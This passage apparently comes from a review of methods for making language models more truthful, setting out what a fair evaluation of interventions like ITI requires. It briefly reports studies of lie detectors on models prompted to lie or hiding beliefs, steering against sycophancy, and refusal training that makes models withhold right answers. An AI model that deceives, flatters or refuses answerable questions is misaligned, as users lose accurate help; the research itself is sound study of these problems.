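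Lie detectors may become more useful as models improve. Cooney and colleagues tested four of them on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This result does not cover concealed beliefs, which most of the detectors had trouble finding.

### A fair test

To show that a method makes a model more accurate, an experiment has to rule out simpler explanations for the gain. In particular, the method must work without being given the correct answer to the test question. ITI meets this condition because it uses labels only to find its heads and directions. The intervention on the True heads and False heads does not, because the researchers needed the correct answer to know which heads to activate.

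The gain also has to come from questions the model previously got wrong. An average can rise because the model becomes more confident in answers that were already right, as in the experiment by Ying and colleagues. Testing only on former errors isn't enough, because any disturbance to the model will turn some wrong answers into right ones. The best reports count both the errors corrected and the right answers made wrong, as *ChainSearch* does with its three improvements and seven failures.

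The test questions should come from a new domain, with the heads, directions and intervention strength fixed in advance. They should also require the model to write its own answers, since ranking supplied answers better may not change what it writes. If the true and false answers differ in style, a classifier given only the style can be used to measure how much of the score is possible without factual knowledge.

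Random heads are a necessary baseline, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) includes one in its tests of steering against sycophancy. The random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen heads and receive the same kind of edit at the same strength, because Wang and Veitch's results changed completely when they used a better edit. A method that beats random heads can still lower accuracy. When Choi and colleagues tested an image model called LLaVA-1.5 on whether objects appear in a picture, random gates lowered its accuracy from 86.9% to 86.1%, and gates based on truth scores lowered it to 86.7%.

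A method should also beat a good prompt that uses the same labelled examples. On LLaMA-7B, prompting with examples scored six points higher than ITI on the combined measure. Prompting needs no access to a model's weights, so a method that changes activations has to offer something more, such as improving on the best prompt when the two are combined.

Finally, the experiment should measure how often the model declines to answer, how informative its answers are, and how well it does on unrelated tasks. Cheang and colleagues found that training a model to refuse can make it withhold right answers too, and measuring only precision can miss such losses. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but they were typically one sentence long and averaged 0.4 supported claims.
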